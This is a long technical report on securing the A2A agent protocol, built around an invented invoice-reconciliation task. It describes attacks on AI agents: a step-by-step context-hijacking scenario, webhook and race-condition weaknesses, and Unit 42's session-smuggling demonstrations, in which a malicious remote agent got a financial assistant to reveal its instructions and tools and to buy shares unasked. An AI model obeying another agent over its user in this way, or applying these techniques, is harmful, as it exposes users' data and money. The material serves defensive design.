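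Datalite's default is less strict. When a task is reported as "completed", it checks the artifacts' size, format, checksum and access rights, then lets the business process continue. This is reasonable when the next step can be reversed. These checks would not be enough for the invoices, because a well-formed report can still contain 800 guesses.

### Errors in the mapping

Mistakes in the last step of the algorithm can undo the earlier steps, even though that step looks trivial. Corti supports two of A2A's transports, JSON-RPC and REST. A client sees all eight states over JSON-RPC, but over REST it sees both "rejected" and "auth-required" as "failed", with a status message that explains the reason. Corti documents this behaviour, but it conflicts with the A2A specification, which requires all of an agent's transports to return equivalent results.

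The effect is serious because "auth-required" means the task is waiting, while "failed" means it is over. If the accounting agent behaved like this, a company using REST could conclude the run had ended and start another. If someone then granted the bank access the first run was waiting for, both runs might pay. The company could check by trying to cancel the supposedly failed task. Corti returns an error when a client tries to cancel a terminal task, so a successful cancellation would show that the task had still been open.

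Spelling also causes trouble because version 0.3 used "completed" where version 1.0 uses `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`, and Ghumare warns that companies will run a mixture of old and new software during the change. The webhook example in the documentation of Clix, a software provider, uses the old spelling and places the event two levels deeper than the specification does, so a strict version 1.0 parser would find no status update in it.

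Two rules prevent most of these errors. First, the mapping must have an entry for every state in every protocol version the company accepts. Second, any other state must leave the local state unchanged and raise an alert. Datalite follows the second rule, so an unknown state never moves the business process forward. Treating unknown states as "working" by default would be worse because it would hide the problem until a deadline passes.

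### When polls, streams and webhooks disagree

A2A updates carry no sequence number, so their order is hard to establish. The timestamp can help only so much, because it is optional and comes from the remote agent's clock. `ListTasks` sorts and filters by this timestamp, so a search for recently changed tasks may miss one that has none. Datalite ignores remote timestamps when it orders updates. The monitor should save them but rely on its own times of receipt, which at least show when the company learned of a change.

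Streams can lose reports as well, for instance when a connection drops. Corti numbers its stream events but does not yet use the numbers to resume where a client left off. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* mentions a fix for events the library lost when an agent sent several in quick succession.

The monitor should poll whenever a stream closes, because the task may not have ended. According to one part of the A2A specification, a REST stream closes when a task is interrupted or terminal. Under another part, an agent should keep its streams open during an authorisation request if the credential will arrive by a separate route.

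Webhooks are the least regular of the three channels. According to the guide *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, the server decides when to send a notification, typically when a task ends or pauses, so even a working webhook may leave out some changes.

When the channels disagree, the monitor should rely on `GetTask` for now. `GetTask` returns the whole record, and a request sent after an update arrived should get a response at least as recent as that update. Depending on its kind, the disagreement may still need attention.

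- If a webhook call reports "completed" and the poll reads "working", the remote agent's storage may be lagging. The monitor polls again for a minute or two. If the two accounts still differ, it treats the state as disputed.
- If the poll reads "completed" and a webhook call then reports "working", the call is probably a late delivery. The monitor ignores it as long as another poll still reads "completed".
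- If one channel reports "completed" and another reports "failed", delay cannot explain it, because a task can end only once. The monitor saves both accounts, stops all follow-up actions and alerts a person.
- If the states agree but the artifacts differ, the monitor first checks which operation supplied them. `ListTasks` leaves artifacts out unless the caller asks for them, so a missing file there means nothing. A changed file in a finished task is grounds for an alert.

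A stubborn disagreement is evidence of a fault or of equivocation. Agreement is weaker evidence, since one server writes all three accounts.

### Forged calls and unverified addresses

The secret that the company sets for a webhook stops forged calls only if the receiver checks it, which the A2A specification requires. Ghumare advises using a different secret for each registration and replacing secrets regularly. Ghumare also advises comparing secrets in a way that takes the same time however many characters match, so that an attacker cannot use response times to guess a secret piece by piece. Google's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A* describes a production receiver as a separate service that authenticates callers and passes messages on, for instance to a queue.

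A shared secret proves only that the caller knows it, and an attacker who can read the accounting firm's logs may know it too. This is another reason a webhook call should do no more than prompt a poll. If an attacker forges a call, the company then makes only one unnecessary request. A flood of forged calls could still cause trouble, so the receiver should limit how many polls they can prompt.

A client could also register a webhook address that belongs to someone else, and the remote agent would send task data there. Lotfi and colleagues include unverified webhook addresses among the eleven weaknesses they list. A2A has no step for the owner of an address to confirm that they want the notifications. The specification only recommends that agents reject private and local network addresses.

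protoLabs AI's *A2A Protocol* explains why that matters. Without a check, its agent would post task data, possibly along with a secret, to a database or other service on its own internal network. Its code looks up the host name once and refuses private addresses. The documentation admits that this is not a complete defence, because the name can point to a public address during the check and to a private one afterwards. Repeating the check on the address at the moment of connection would close that gap.

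The accounting firm has to apply this protection, but the company can check for unfamiliar webhook addresses. A2A lets a client list the addresses registered for a task, and the monitor can compare them with the single address it set. An unfamiliar entry means invoice data may be going elsewhere. A dishonest firm could leave entries out of its list, so the check helps mainly against outsiders and mistakes.

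### Artifacts that arrive in pieces

A remote agent can stream a large artifact in chunks. A chunk may carry a flag for appending it to the earlier ones and another marking it as the last. The format has no chunk number, total length or hash, which Lotfi and colleagues count as a weakness.

Suppose the accounting agent sends its report in ten chunks of 100 invoices. The connection drops after the fourth chunk, and the company reconnects in time for the seventh. If the company's software appends whatever arrives, it ends up with a report on 800 invoices and a flag marking it complete, and nothing in the chunks shows that 200 entries are missing.

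The monitor should treat streamed chunks as a preview. Once the task ends, it should call `GetTask`, download the whole artifact and store it with a hash that the monitor computes itself. It should do this promptly because agents may discard finished tasks. For example, protoLabs AI's agent keeps them in memory only until a cleanup process removes them. The company can also ask at the outset for a report with exactly 1,000 rows and a total, which makes an accidental gap easy to spot. A hash from the accounting agent would also help detect accidental gaps, but neither a hash nor a signature would expose a dishonest report.

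### A deadline for every wait

A2A sets no time limit on interrupted states, so the company has to set its own. Crynux's *Task State Transitions*, the rules of a decentralised network for AI computing, offers a simple model in which each state has its own deadline and moving to another state cancels the previous deadline. A central relay enforces the deadlines, and the machine that does the work cannot abort a task itself.

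This model alone would not suit the company, because the accounting agent controls the state changes and could restart the clock indefinitely by alternating between working and input-required. The company therefore also needs a deadline for the whole task that no state change resets. Datalite requires either such a deadline or an explicit decision to wait without one. The figures below are invented.

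| Wait | Limit | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a send call | 30 seconds | Resend only if repeats are known to be safe; otherwise ask a person |
| submitted | 1 hour | Cancel |
| working | 24 hours in total | Cancel and look for payments |
| input-required | 4 hours | Cancel without answering |
| auth-required | 1 hour | Refuse access and cancel |
| Reply to a cancel request | 15 minutes | Withdraw bank access and treat payments as uncertain |
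| reported complete | 2 working days | Keep the fee on hold and alert the finance officer |
| Whole task | 3 days | Cancel, whatever the state |

Silence must never count as consent, so the company leaves an expired question unanswered and refuses an expired access request. Cancellation may fail, so the company also withdraws any access it gave. Under Datalite's sensible rule, a success report that arrives after the company has cancelled goes into the history but does not restart the business process.

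The first limit is that the company cannot poll until it has a task identifier, so if the reply is lost, it does not know whether the accounting agent has begun. To prepare for this, Datalite admits a remote agent only after sending it the same message twice and confirming that it does not start the work twice.

Deadlines also deal with circular delegation, another weakness that Lotfi and colleagues list. The accounting agent might pass the foreign-currency invoices to a second firm's agent, which then asks the accounting agent for the suppliers' payment history. If the accounting agent won't answer until the currency work is finished, each agent waits for the other. The company sees only legal states and a task that never finishes.

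Agents can limit a loop by counting handovers. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* includes a call-depth value in its messages, and each agent has a limit on it. This works only if every agent in the chain passes the value on honestly. Deadlines do not require that cooperation, because if each party stops waiting when its own time limit expires, the loop lasts no longer than the shortest limit in it. When a user's interface cannot display a question, Solace's system returns an error or denies the request instead of leaving the task waiting for an answer.

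### Nine reports on the invoice task

In this invented run, the company relies mainly on webhooks and makes few scheduled polls. Its staff answer the agent's question at 10:30, and the finance officer grants bank access at 11:20.

| Received | Report | The monitor's verdict | Local state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Reply to the send call: submitted | Accept as the first report and store both identifiers | acknowledged |
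| 09:10 | Poll: working | Accept | in progress |
| 09:40 | Webhook: input-required | The secret is right and a poll agrees, so accept and pass the question to staff | question pending |
| 09:41 | Webhook: the same report again | Duplicate: confirm receipt and do nothing | question pending |
| 10:15 | Webhook: completed, with a wrong secret | Refuse and log | question pending |
| 11:10 | Webhook: auth-required | A poll agrees, so accept and pass the request to the finance officer | access request pending |
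| 12:05 | Poll: completed, with two artifacts | Accept, because the monitor may have missed "working"; note the gap, save the artifacts and withdraw bank access | reported complete |
| 12:07 | Webhook: working, without a timestamp | A poll still reads "completed", so treat this as a late delivery | reported complete |
| 14:20 | Poll: working | Refuse, because the task had ended; save both records and alert the finance officer | reported complete, disputed |

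The reports at 12:07 and 14:20 both gave the status as "working", but only the second contradicts the current record. The monitor found that contradiction because it didn't stop at the first terminal state and read the finished task again before the company released any money.

### What the monitor cannot catch

The monitor reads the record only when it polls. If the accounting agent reopened a finished task and closed it again between two polls without changing the artifacts, both polls would return the same record. A stream would show the reopening only if the agent reported it. Polling more often leaves less time for this to happen between polls but does not rule it out.

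The company also can't tell from a report when the change happened. The agent could make all the payments at 11:25 and go on reporting "working" until the evening. The company would have an accurate record of when each report arrived, but only the bank's records would show when the payments were made.

Other problems produce no irregular change. If two of the company's own programs answer the same question at once, the task may continue on the wrong answer even though every state change was permitted. The check also misses false reports and pretexts, because they use only permitted changes.

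## Controlling who may read, continue or cancel a task

A monitor on the requester's side can check a change only after the remote agent has made it. Access control acts before the change, on the remote agent's side. For every request, the accounting firm's server checks whether the caller may perform that action on that task. The firm has other clients, perhaps including the company's suppliers and competitors, and even a legal change does harm if the wrong party causes it.

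### Who may do what

In A2A, only the remote agent can change a task's state. A client can send a message that starts a task, answer a question so that the task can continue, or request cancellation. The matrix applies this to the invoice task. Its last column covers the case where the accounting agent becomes an intermediary by passing the foreign-currency invoices to a second firm.

| Operation | Requester (the company) | Remote agent (the accounting agent) | Another client of the firm | Intermediary |
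|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Yes, with a message that names no task | Decides whether a message becomes a task | Only its own tasks | Yes, a separate task at the second firm |
| Read | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, both tasks |
| Send message | Yes, until the task ends | Yes, in status updates | No | Yes, to the second firm's task |
| Cancel | May ask | Decides | No | May ask the second firm |
| Subscribe | Yes | Supplies the stream | No | Yes, to the second firm's task |
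| Set state | No | Yes | No | Only in the record it keeps for the company |

The "no" entries for another client are defaults that the firm can relax, for example to let the company's auditor read the task. The A2A Protocol specification allows a server to grant access by user, role, project, organisation or a rule of its own. If the firm grants access by organisation, any program at the company can cancel the payment run. If it grants access by user, the finance officer may be unable to see a task that another department's agent started. A sensible compromise is to let the whole finance department read the task but allow only the finance officer and the program that started the task to change it.

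Controlling access to a task requires separate read and write rights. The documentation of the A2A Java SDK, the official Java library, shows one way to assign them. Cancelling a task, sending it a message, and adding or deleting a webhook all require the write right. Treating a new webhook as a write is prudent because the webhook sends task data to an address the caller chooses. Sending a message that starts a new task requires a create right, and the server then records the caller as the task's owner. Listing tasks requires the read right for each task in the list.

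An intermediary keeps the two tasks separate. According to MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that passes requests on to others) generates its own task and context identifiers for the requests it receives. The company would therefore have no identifier for the second firm's task and no right to it. If the company cancels its task, the accounting agent has to send its own cancel request to the second firm, and the company has to rely on the accounting agent's report that it did so.

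### What the specification requires of a server

Section 13 of the A2A Protocol specification requires a server to check that the caller is authorised before every operation, including returning or cancelling a task, opening a stream and changing a webhook. This check must come before any database query that could reveal whether a forbidden task exists. A task list may contain only tasks that the caller is allowed to see, even if the request has no filter.

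Taken literally, that last rule is awkward, because a server often has to look up a task to learn who owns it. A server can avoid the problem by putting the caller into the query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks WHERE id = :task AND owner = :caller
```

A missing task and a forbidden one then both return nothing, so the rest of the program cannot treat them differently by mistake.

The specification's error rules need some interpretation because two of them cover the same case. One requires a server to return an authorisation error when a caller lacks permission, such as when a caller tries to open another user's task. The other requires the server to return "not found" for a task that the caller cannot access. An authorisation error would confirm that the task exists, which the specification forbids. The safest reading is that a server should return "not found" whenever the caller may not read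 the task, and an authorisation error only when the caller may read it but not do what it asked. For example, an auditor who tries to cancel the payment run would get an authorisation error.

The total number of tasks included in a task list can also leak information. If a server counts tasks before filtering out those a client may not see, the client can infer how much work the firm is doing for others. An automated reviewer found a leak of this kind in *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization* (kabir, 2026), the June proposal for access checks in the Java library.

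The specification requires the checks, but the software does not always do so. A2A Project's *A2A Server*, a guide to the Java library, lists task authorisation as an optional step. But under the library's main documentation, a deployment with several users must turn the checks on and should avoid policies that let callers use a task with no recorded owner. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released* reports that version 1.2.0 closes gaps in the checks that version 1.1.0 introduced. A firm could run the official library and still leave each client's tasks open to its other clients. The specification recommends that agents document their access policy, so the company can ask for that document before it sends any invoices.

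### Why an identifier must not grant access

A task identifier, even a long random one, is not a safe substitute for a password. The specification requires identifiers to be unique but not hard to guess, and its own examples include `task-123`. Even a random identifier is exposed in many places during normal use. The REST transport includes it in the web address, which servers and proxies routinely log. It also appears in every webhook notification, and clients may cite it in messages about other tasks.

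The company can replace a stolen access token and keep the task, but A2A has no way to change the task identifier once the accounting agent has generated it. If the identifier alone granted access, anyone who had ever seen it could read or cancel the task for as long as the record existed. The server should use the identifier only to find the task, and should check the caller's credentials to decide what the caller may do with it.

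File links can bypass this separation. In one of the specification's examples, an artifact is a link with a token in the web address. Anyone who copies such a link can probably download the file without passing the task's access check, so the firm should make these links expire quickly.

### Contexts without an owner

The A2A rules are much weaker for contexts, the identifiers that group several tasks into one conversation. Lotfi and colleagues rank this as one of the two most severe of their eleven findings. They argue that a server ties a task to an authenticated caller, but a context has no creator field, access token or authorisation requirement of its own. Any authenticated client that knows a context identifier can start a new task in that conversation.

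Suppose that one of the company's suppliers also uses the accounting firm and has found the company's context identifier in a misdirected log file.

1. The supplier logs in with its own valid credentials.
2. It sends a message that includes the company's context identifier but no task identifier. A2A allows this as the normal way to start a new task in an existing conversation.
3. The server has no task identifier to compare with the context, so its consistency check passes. It creates a task that belongs to the supplier.
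4. The accounting agent loads the conversation so far, including prices and earlier approvals, and uses it to answer the supplier's question about competing offers.
5. The supplier adds that the company has agreed to accept its invoices without a purchase order. This message joins the history.
6. Next month the company starts a task in the same context, and the accounting agent pays the supplier's unmatched invoices.

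The supplier never accesses any of the company's tasks, so every task check works as intended. Those checks help hide the intrusion. If the company lists the tasks in its context, the server leaves out the supplier's task because it belongs to someone else. The company's monitor also shows only legal changes.

The specification makes the attack easier by recommending that agents use a shared context to give relevant answers. The attacker needs a valid identifier, which limits who can try, but some designs make identifiers easy to guess. Eon's engineers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describe putting the application, user and session into the context identifier, which the remote agent uses to work out who is asking. They warn that this works only because they own both the client and the remote agent. In a service open to other companies, a client could pose as another user by writing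 that user's name into the identifier.

Lotfi and colleagues may overstate how much the specification leaves out. They read the access rules in section 13 as covering only task operations. The section lists only those, but its second sentence applies the rules to "tasks and other resources", and it requires a check on every request. A strict implementer could conclude that contexts need protection too. The specification clearly lacks a rule on who owns a context, and without one the server has nothing to check the caller against.

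The maintainers had already discussed the problem in public. In March 2026 the developer amit-raut reported it in version 0.3.25 of the Python library. His or her code proposal, *fix(security)*, would add an optional check that makes the first caller to use a context its owner. One maintainer replied that the protocol does not limit a context to one user and that the agent's developer must decide who may use each context. Another added that the version 1.0 library records an owner for each task but stores nothing by context. It passes the context identifier and details of the authenticated user to the developer's own code.

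This fairly describes who can fix the problem, but developers do make mistakes. The second maintainer also mentioned correcting a few bad patterns in the project's own sample code. Other libraries do store contexts. In Pydantic's *fasta2a*, a Python library for A2A servers, the function that loads a conversation takes only the context identifier, so anyone who supplies the identifier gets the conversation unless the developer checks the caller somewhere else.

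### Giving each context an owner

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record the authenticated creator of each context. Let $o(c)$ be the owner of context $c$, and let $M(c)$ be the set of other clients the owner has admitted. The server accepts a message from client $k$ only if

$$k = o(c) \quad \text{or} \quad k \in M(c),$$

and otherwise refuses it without reading the conversation. They tested the rule with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. With A2A's existing protections alone, Alloy found a case where one client entered another's context. With the ownership rule added, it did not. That supports the logic of the rule but doesn't test any real server. The A2A steering committee has responded to their report, and they are working with it on changes to the specification.

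The rule makes legitimate group conversations harder. The company's purchasing agent, its finance agent and an outside auditor might all need to work in one context, but the server would refuse two of them until the owner let them in. A2A has no operation for inviting or removing a member, so each firm would have to invent one unless the protocol were extended. The formula also doesn't settle questions about membership, such as whether the auditor may write as well as read, and who takes over when the owner's account closes.

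Making the whole company the owner would avoid most of this, but any program inside the company could then read or distort the conversation. The firm also needs a stable way to identify the owner. If it uses a certificate's fingerprint, one option amit-raut suggests, the company loses access to its own context when it renews the certificate.

Ownership records also have to survive a restart. The first version of amit-raut's check kept them in memory, and an automated reviewer pointed out that attackers could take over contexts after the server restarted. Under a first-caller rule, an attacker would only have to send a message before the real owner did.

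Until its provider has such a rule, the company can start a new context for each month's invoices and keep context identifiers confidential. The accounting agent then loses what it learned about the suppliers, but an intruder's message can affect only one month's invoices.

### Streams that outlast the permission

Suppose an outside bookkeeper opens a live stream of the invoice task at 9:00, and the company ends the bookkeeper's contract and revokes their access token at 10:00. New requests with that token fail, but the open stream may continue to deliver updates and artifacts until the task ends.

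Lotfi and colleagues report this leak. A server must authenticate each incoming request, but a stream is a single request that can last for hours, so a server that checks only at the start complies with the rule. The server should close the bookkeeper's stream, which A2A permits as long as other streams for the task stay open. Keeping the stream open but withholding updates would break another rule, that every open stream for a task must receive the same events.

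To stop sending updates to a caller whose access has been revoked, the server has to remember which caller opened each stream. It can then close that caller's streams on revocation, or repeat the access check at intervals. With a check every 60 seconds, the caller could see at most another minute of updates. A third option is to end each stream when its token expires and make the client subscribe again.

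Revoking the bookkeeper's token does not stop notifications to a webhook address that the bookkeeper registered, because a registration must last until the task is complete or someone deletes it. The firm should also delete these registrations when it revokes access, and the company can check the list of addresses itself.

### A cancellation that arrives during a payment

Even correct permissions can fail if two parties act at the same time. A program may check a condition, then act on the result after the condition has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and Lotfi and colleagues include it in their list for A2A.

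In the invoice task, the company notices a mistake and asks to cancel it just as the accounting agent is about to pay. On the firm's server, one program handles the cancel request and another makes the payments.

| Step | Cancel program | Payment program | State in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "working", so the task can still stop | | working |
| 2 | | Reads "working", so it may pay | working |
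| 3 | | Sends 930 payments to the bank | working |
| 4 | Writes "canceled" and informs the company | | canceled |
| 5 | | Writes "completed" | completed |

Both programs had permission, and both checks were correct when they ran. The company hears that the task has stopped, although 46,200 euros have left its account. Its monitor would catch step 5, because a task cannot leave a terminal state. But if steps 4 and 5 happened in the opposite order and the company polled only after both, it would see an ordinary change from working to canceled.

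A version number can prevent this. The record carries a number $v$ that rises by one with every write. A writer states the version $e$ that it read, and the store compares and writes in a single indivisible step called compare-and-swap:

$$(s, v) \rightarrow \begin{cases} (s', v+1) & \text{if } v = e \\ (s, v) \text{ and an error} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the new one. Suppose both programs read version 7. The cancel program writes "canceled" in step 4 and raises the version to 8, so the store rejects the write of "completed" in step 5. The record is now consistent but still misleading, because the bank has paid.

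The payment program must therefore write to the record before it contacts the bank. It adds an internal note, "payment started", and states that it expects version 7. There are two possible outcomes:

- If the payment program writes first, the store refuses the cancellation. The cancel program reads the record again, finds the note and returns A2A's error for a task that cannot be cancelled. The company knows that money is on its way.
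- If the cancel program writes first, the store refuses the note. The payment program stops, and the bank receives nothing.

If the payment program crashes just after writing the note, the record does not show whether the bank received the payments. The program should give each payment a fixed reference so that the bank can recognise a repeat, or check the bank statement before trying again. It could also pay in ten batches of 93 and write a note before each, so that a cancellation stops the batches that have not begun. The accounting agent should then attach a list of the payments it made before the task stopped.

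Recording ownership can also involve a race. A reviewer of kabir's proposal noticed that the Java code checked whether a task had an owner and recorded one in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both find no owner. This is safe only if the developer's own code keeps the first owner and ignores the second.

### Whether task stores can refuse an outdated write

An A2A task record has no version field, so any protection depends on the software that stores it. In several common stores, the update function has no parameter for a version. Pydantic's function takes a task identifier, the new state and any new artifacts or messages. Huawei's *task store* (2026), part of a C++ library, takes the whole task and details of the call. The function in a2a_rs_server's *task_store.rs*, written in Rust, takes only the task. The Rust store locks each operation, but reading a task and later saving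 it are two operations, so both writes in the example would succeed.

A developer could add checks behind these functions, for instance to refuse any change to a finished task. But the store still couldn't detect whether a write was based on the latest record, because the writer has no way to specify which version it read.

Other libraries protect finished tasks better. The documentation of turul-a2a, another Rust library, requires the store to check for a terminal state and write the new one in one atomic step. If two programs try to end a task at once, exactly one succeeds, and the other gets an error and adds no events. In a database, the update command itself can exclude finished tasks. This would keep the record from changing after step 4, but it would not control the order of two writes to a task that is still running.

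Version numbers also cover that case. a2akit's *Storage* combines protection for terminal states with optimistic concurrency, which lets everyone read freely but refuses outdated writes. A Rust library's *TaskVersion* type serves the same purpose, but a value of 0 means that version tracking is off, so an implementer should check that it is on. Outside A2A, a user asks in a *Feature Request* on the LangChain forum for an expected value on writes to the data store of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, because simultaneous writes can lose data.

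The Agentic AI Foundation counts six official A2A libraries, and these are only a few examples, but they show that an implementer cannot assume the protection is in place.

Comparing states is a weaker test than comparing versions. A task may go from "working" to "input-required" and back while a slow program still holds the old record. The state is "working" both times, so a comparison of states would accept the program's outdated write. A comparison of versions would reject it because the version would have risen by two.

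The company still cannot state which version of the task it has seen, because A2A requests have no field for it. It cannot ask the agent to cancel only if payment has not begun, or to use an answer only if the question still stands. It can send all its requests about one task through a single program, which at least stops two of its own systems from giving different answers.

### Task-based access control

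The checks so far control who may use a task record, but not what the accounting agent may do with its tools while it works. Many services control that with OAuth, a standard for issuing access tokens. Each token carries scopes that specify what its holder may do. Scopes are often broad. In Google Cloud's A2A service, for example, a token with either of two scopes would pass the scope check both for reading a task and for deleting a webhook registration.

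AGNTCY promotes task-based access control as a finer alternative. An administrator registers the agent, which gets an identity that others can verify cryptographically. The administrator then writes rules that name the tools the agent may call, allow or deny each call, and can require a person's approval. For the invoices, a rule could let the accounting agent read purchase orders freely but require approval for each payment run.

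A rule adds to ordinary scopes by naming a specific tool instead of a broad area of access. The system also checks the rule at every call, while a scope normally stays fixed until the token expires. If the company withdraws payment permission at 11:00, the change can apply to the next payment without waiting for a new token.

Despite its name, the "Tasks" field in a rule contains the names of tools, not A2A task identifiers. AGNTCY calls this standing authority because the permission belongs to the agent and continues after any one task ends. An accounting agent with permission to pay this month's invoices would still have that permission next month. AGNTCY also describes task-bound authority, a credential tied to one task identifier, one set of actions and a short lifetime, but its service does not issue such credentials today. Its sample credential builds on published OAuth extensions,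 so task-bound authority differs more from plain scopes than from OAuth as a whole.

A2A messages also don't name the operation the caller wants. The accounting agent has to infer from ordinary text whether the company wants a comparison or a payment, so an automatic rule has nothing definite to check. For now, AGNTCY applies its rules when the agent calls a tool through MCP, because that request includes the tool's name.

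AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources it expects the work to involve. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could gain new rights by claiming them. The accounting agent could then refuse an unexpected payment order before calling any tools.

### Who enforces the rules

The controls on task records all run on the accounting firm's server. If the firm is honest, they protect the company from the firm's other clients, from outsiders and from some of the firm's own programming errors. A dishonest firm can ignore a cancel request or let a competitor read the task, because the firm itself enforces the rules.

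A rule binds the accounting agent only if someone else enforces it. The bank can refuse payments above 50,000 euros and stop accepting the agent's token when the company withdraws it, whatever the task record shows. AGNTCY's checks on tool calls can work the same way if the company or the bank runs the server that provides the tool, but not if the accounting firm does. Reading is harder to control. Once the firm has the invoices, no outside server can stop it from showing them to a competitor, so the company should leave out details not needed for the comparison.

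## Answering requests for more input or for authorisation

Leaving details out of the first message helps only if the company also withholds them later. A remote agent can pause the task to ask for those details or for access to the bank, and A2A permits the pause whether or not the agent needs what it requests. The company's monitor therefore accepts the change in task state, and someone on the company's side has to judge the request.

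### What A2A requires during a pause

A2A has one interrupted state for missing information and another for missing authority. An agent that lacks authority needs a credential. The A2A Protocol specification uses that term for both an access token and a person's approval of a destructive action.

| | input-required | auth-required |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent lacks | Information | A credential |
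| Explanation to the client | No rule; an example puts the question in the status message | Required in the status message, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |
| How the answer travels | In a new message with the same task identifier | Through a separate channel, unless the parties have agreed to use messages |
| When work can resume | After the answer | As soon as the agent has the credential, without a message from the client |
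| Refusal | No specific rule | The agent should accept messages that correct or reject the request |

An agent may resume without notice once it has a new credential, so the specification recommends that the client follow the task by stream, webhook or polling. Payments could go out seconds after the company's finance officer grants access, so any objection should come before the grant.

A reply cannot specify which question it answers. If the accounting agent changes its question while the company's staff are preparing a reply, a bare "yes" could count as the answer to the new question. The company should read the task again just before it replies, and its reply should restate what it is confirming, as in "invoice 7731 belongs to purchase order B".

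The explanation for an authorisation request is free text unless the parties agree on a format. The a2a-rust library has a convention with four parts: a web address for the user to visit, the authentication scheme, the scopes requested and a readable explanation. Because the accounting agent would write all four, the finance officer should open the bank's own site or app instead of following the link, and judge the request by the access that the bank's page describes.

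Remote agents sometimes request proof instead of access. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) covers an extension that lets a remote agent request verifiable credentials during a task. These are signed statements, such as a certification from an independent body, that the recipient can check cryptographically. A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is experimental, so its format may still change.

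### Three checks before an answer leaves the company

The company can put every request through the same checks, whichever state it arrives in.

1. **Does the task need it?** The company should compare the request with its original instructions, because the agent's explanation can make almost anything sound necessary. It helps to ask which step would fail without an answer. If two purchase orders share a number, the agent cannot match the twelve invoices that cite it.
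2. **May this party have it?** A confidentiality agreement or data-protection law may forbid sharing even useful data. The company also has to consider what happens to the data afterwards. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, a proposal for recording consent between agents, points out that an OAuth scope can permit an action but cannot express conditions such as whether the recipient may store the result or share it with a third agent. The company has to put those conditions in its contract.
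3. **Who must approve?** A program can repeat facts that the accounting agent already has. Staff can settle factual questions about invoices. Anything that moves money, changes a payee or widens access should go to the finance officer.

| Request | Outcome of the checks | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which purchase order applies to these twelve invoices? | Needed, and the firm already has both orders; staff decide | The order for each invoice |
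| What do other suppliers charge for these goods? | Not needed | Decline |
| What instructions and tools does your agent have? | Not needed, and suspicious | Decline and alert a person |
| Has this supplier changed its bank account? | Needed; the finance officer decides | Confirm only after calling the supplier on a known number |
| May we go ahead with the payments? (sent as input-required) | A request for authorisation under the wrong label | Send it to the finance officer |

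The last row shows why the company should not sort requests by task state alone. If it sends every input-required question to junior staff, a clerk's "yes" could pass for the finance officer's approval.

The company can decline a question without ending the task. It can tell the accounting agent to continue without the information and to list any affected invoices as unmatched. An agent that really needed the answer can then identify those invoices.

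### Session smuggling

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on requesters that answer too freely. In this attack, which Unit 42 calls agent session smuggling, a malicious remote agent adds its own turns between a legitimate request and the expected reply.

In the setup, a financial assistant served a user, could buy shares, and delegated news research to a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the user looked up an investment portfolio and then asked for a briefing on the AI market. The research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. Over the course of these questions, the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools, the formats for calling them and the user's earlier conversation. The financial assistant's log has 17 entries between the request for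 news and the final answer.

In the second demonstration, the research assistant presented extra instructions as requirements for processing the request. The financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for, and still delivered the news summary. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew which tools the victim had. The first attack could supply that information.

The extra turns passed only between the two agents, so a user would have seen an ordinary question and answer. Unit 42 could watch them because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step, while a production chat window would probably hide those steps. The task record may not reveal such turns later either, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep in it, so a company needs its own log of every message in both directions.

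Unit 42 thinks the attack exploits the trust that agents place in their partners by default, rather than a vulnerability in A2A, and that any protocol that keeps a history of earlier turns would be open to it. That seems right, since the financial assistant could have refused every request without breaking an A2A rule. A new version of A2A is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Unit 42 considered MCP less exposed because MCP servers generally keep no session history, but the difference is now smaller because MCP's Tasks extension lets a server pause a task and ask for input.

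The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but Unit 42 reports no success rate across repeated trials or different models, and it had not seen the attack used outside its own tests.

### How far the defences go

Unit 42 regards human approval outside the conversation as the most effective defence. Before a sensitive action, the software pauses and asks the user to confirm it in a fixed part of the interface or through a push notification, where the language model cannot alter the text. This would probably have stopped the share purchase, but it would have stopped the disclosures only if the software also treated answering a clarification question as a sensitive action, which few designers would do.

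A second defence is to check that the exchange stays on topic. The client stores a summary of the user's original request, compares each later instruction with it and ends the session if an instruction strays too far. Such a check would detect an instruction to buy shares when the user had asked for a news summary. A question about other suppliers' prices is much closer to invoice reconciliation, and a check strict enough to block it might also block the legitimate question about duplicate order numbers. Unit 42 gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how strict a workable check would be.

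Verifying an agent's identity, for instance through signed Agent Cards, stops an impostor from posing as the accounting firm. Unit 42 acknowledges that this does not prevent a trusted agent from being subverted. It also recommends showing users what their agent is doing. That could help in a short chat, but nobody is likely to watch a run of 1,000 invoices.

The company can protect itself better by limiting the information and tools it gives the answering program. The program needs the agent's question and the data for this task, but not the bank connection, other conversations or the company's internal instructions. No question, however persuasive, can then get the program to reveal a price list it was never given or make a payment with a tool it does not have.

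### What an authorisation request grants

A move to auth-required means only that the agent has asked for authority. If the task then goes back to working, the company's program may wrongly record that the finance officer agreed, when the accounting agent simply went ahead without approval. The company should check for approval in its own records or the bank's, never infer it from the sequence of states.

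Another mistake is to treat one approval as valid for the rest of the task. If the officer approves a payment run and the company then sends corrected invoices in the same task, the earlier approval should not cover the new payments.

A2A's working draft has rules against both mistakes, which AGNTCY quotes from section 7.6.4 as it stood in August 2026. An agent must not treat the auth-required state by itself as authorisation for any operation, and nobody may assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. Neither rule is in the released version 1.0's three subsections on in-task authorisation, 7.6.1 to 7.6.3. Ghumare's guide to version 1.0 attributes both rules to "the spec" without distinguishing the draft from the release, so its readers could wrongly assume that every version 1.0 agent has to follow them.

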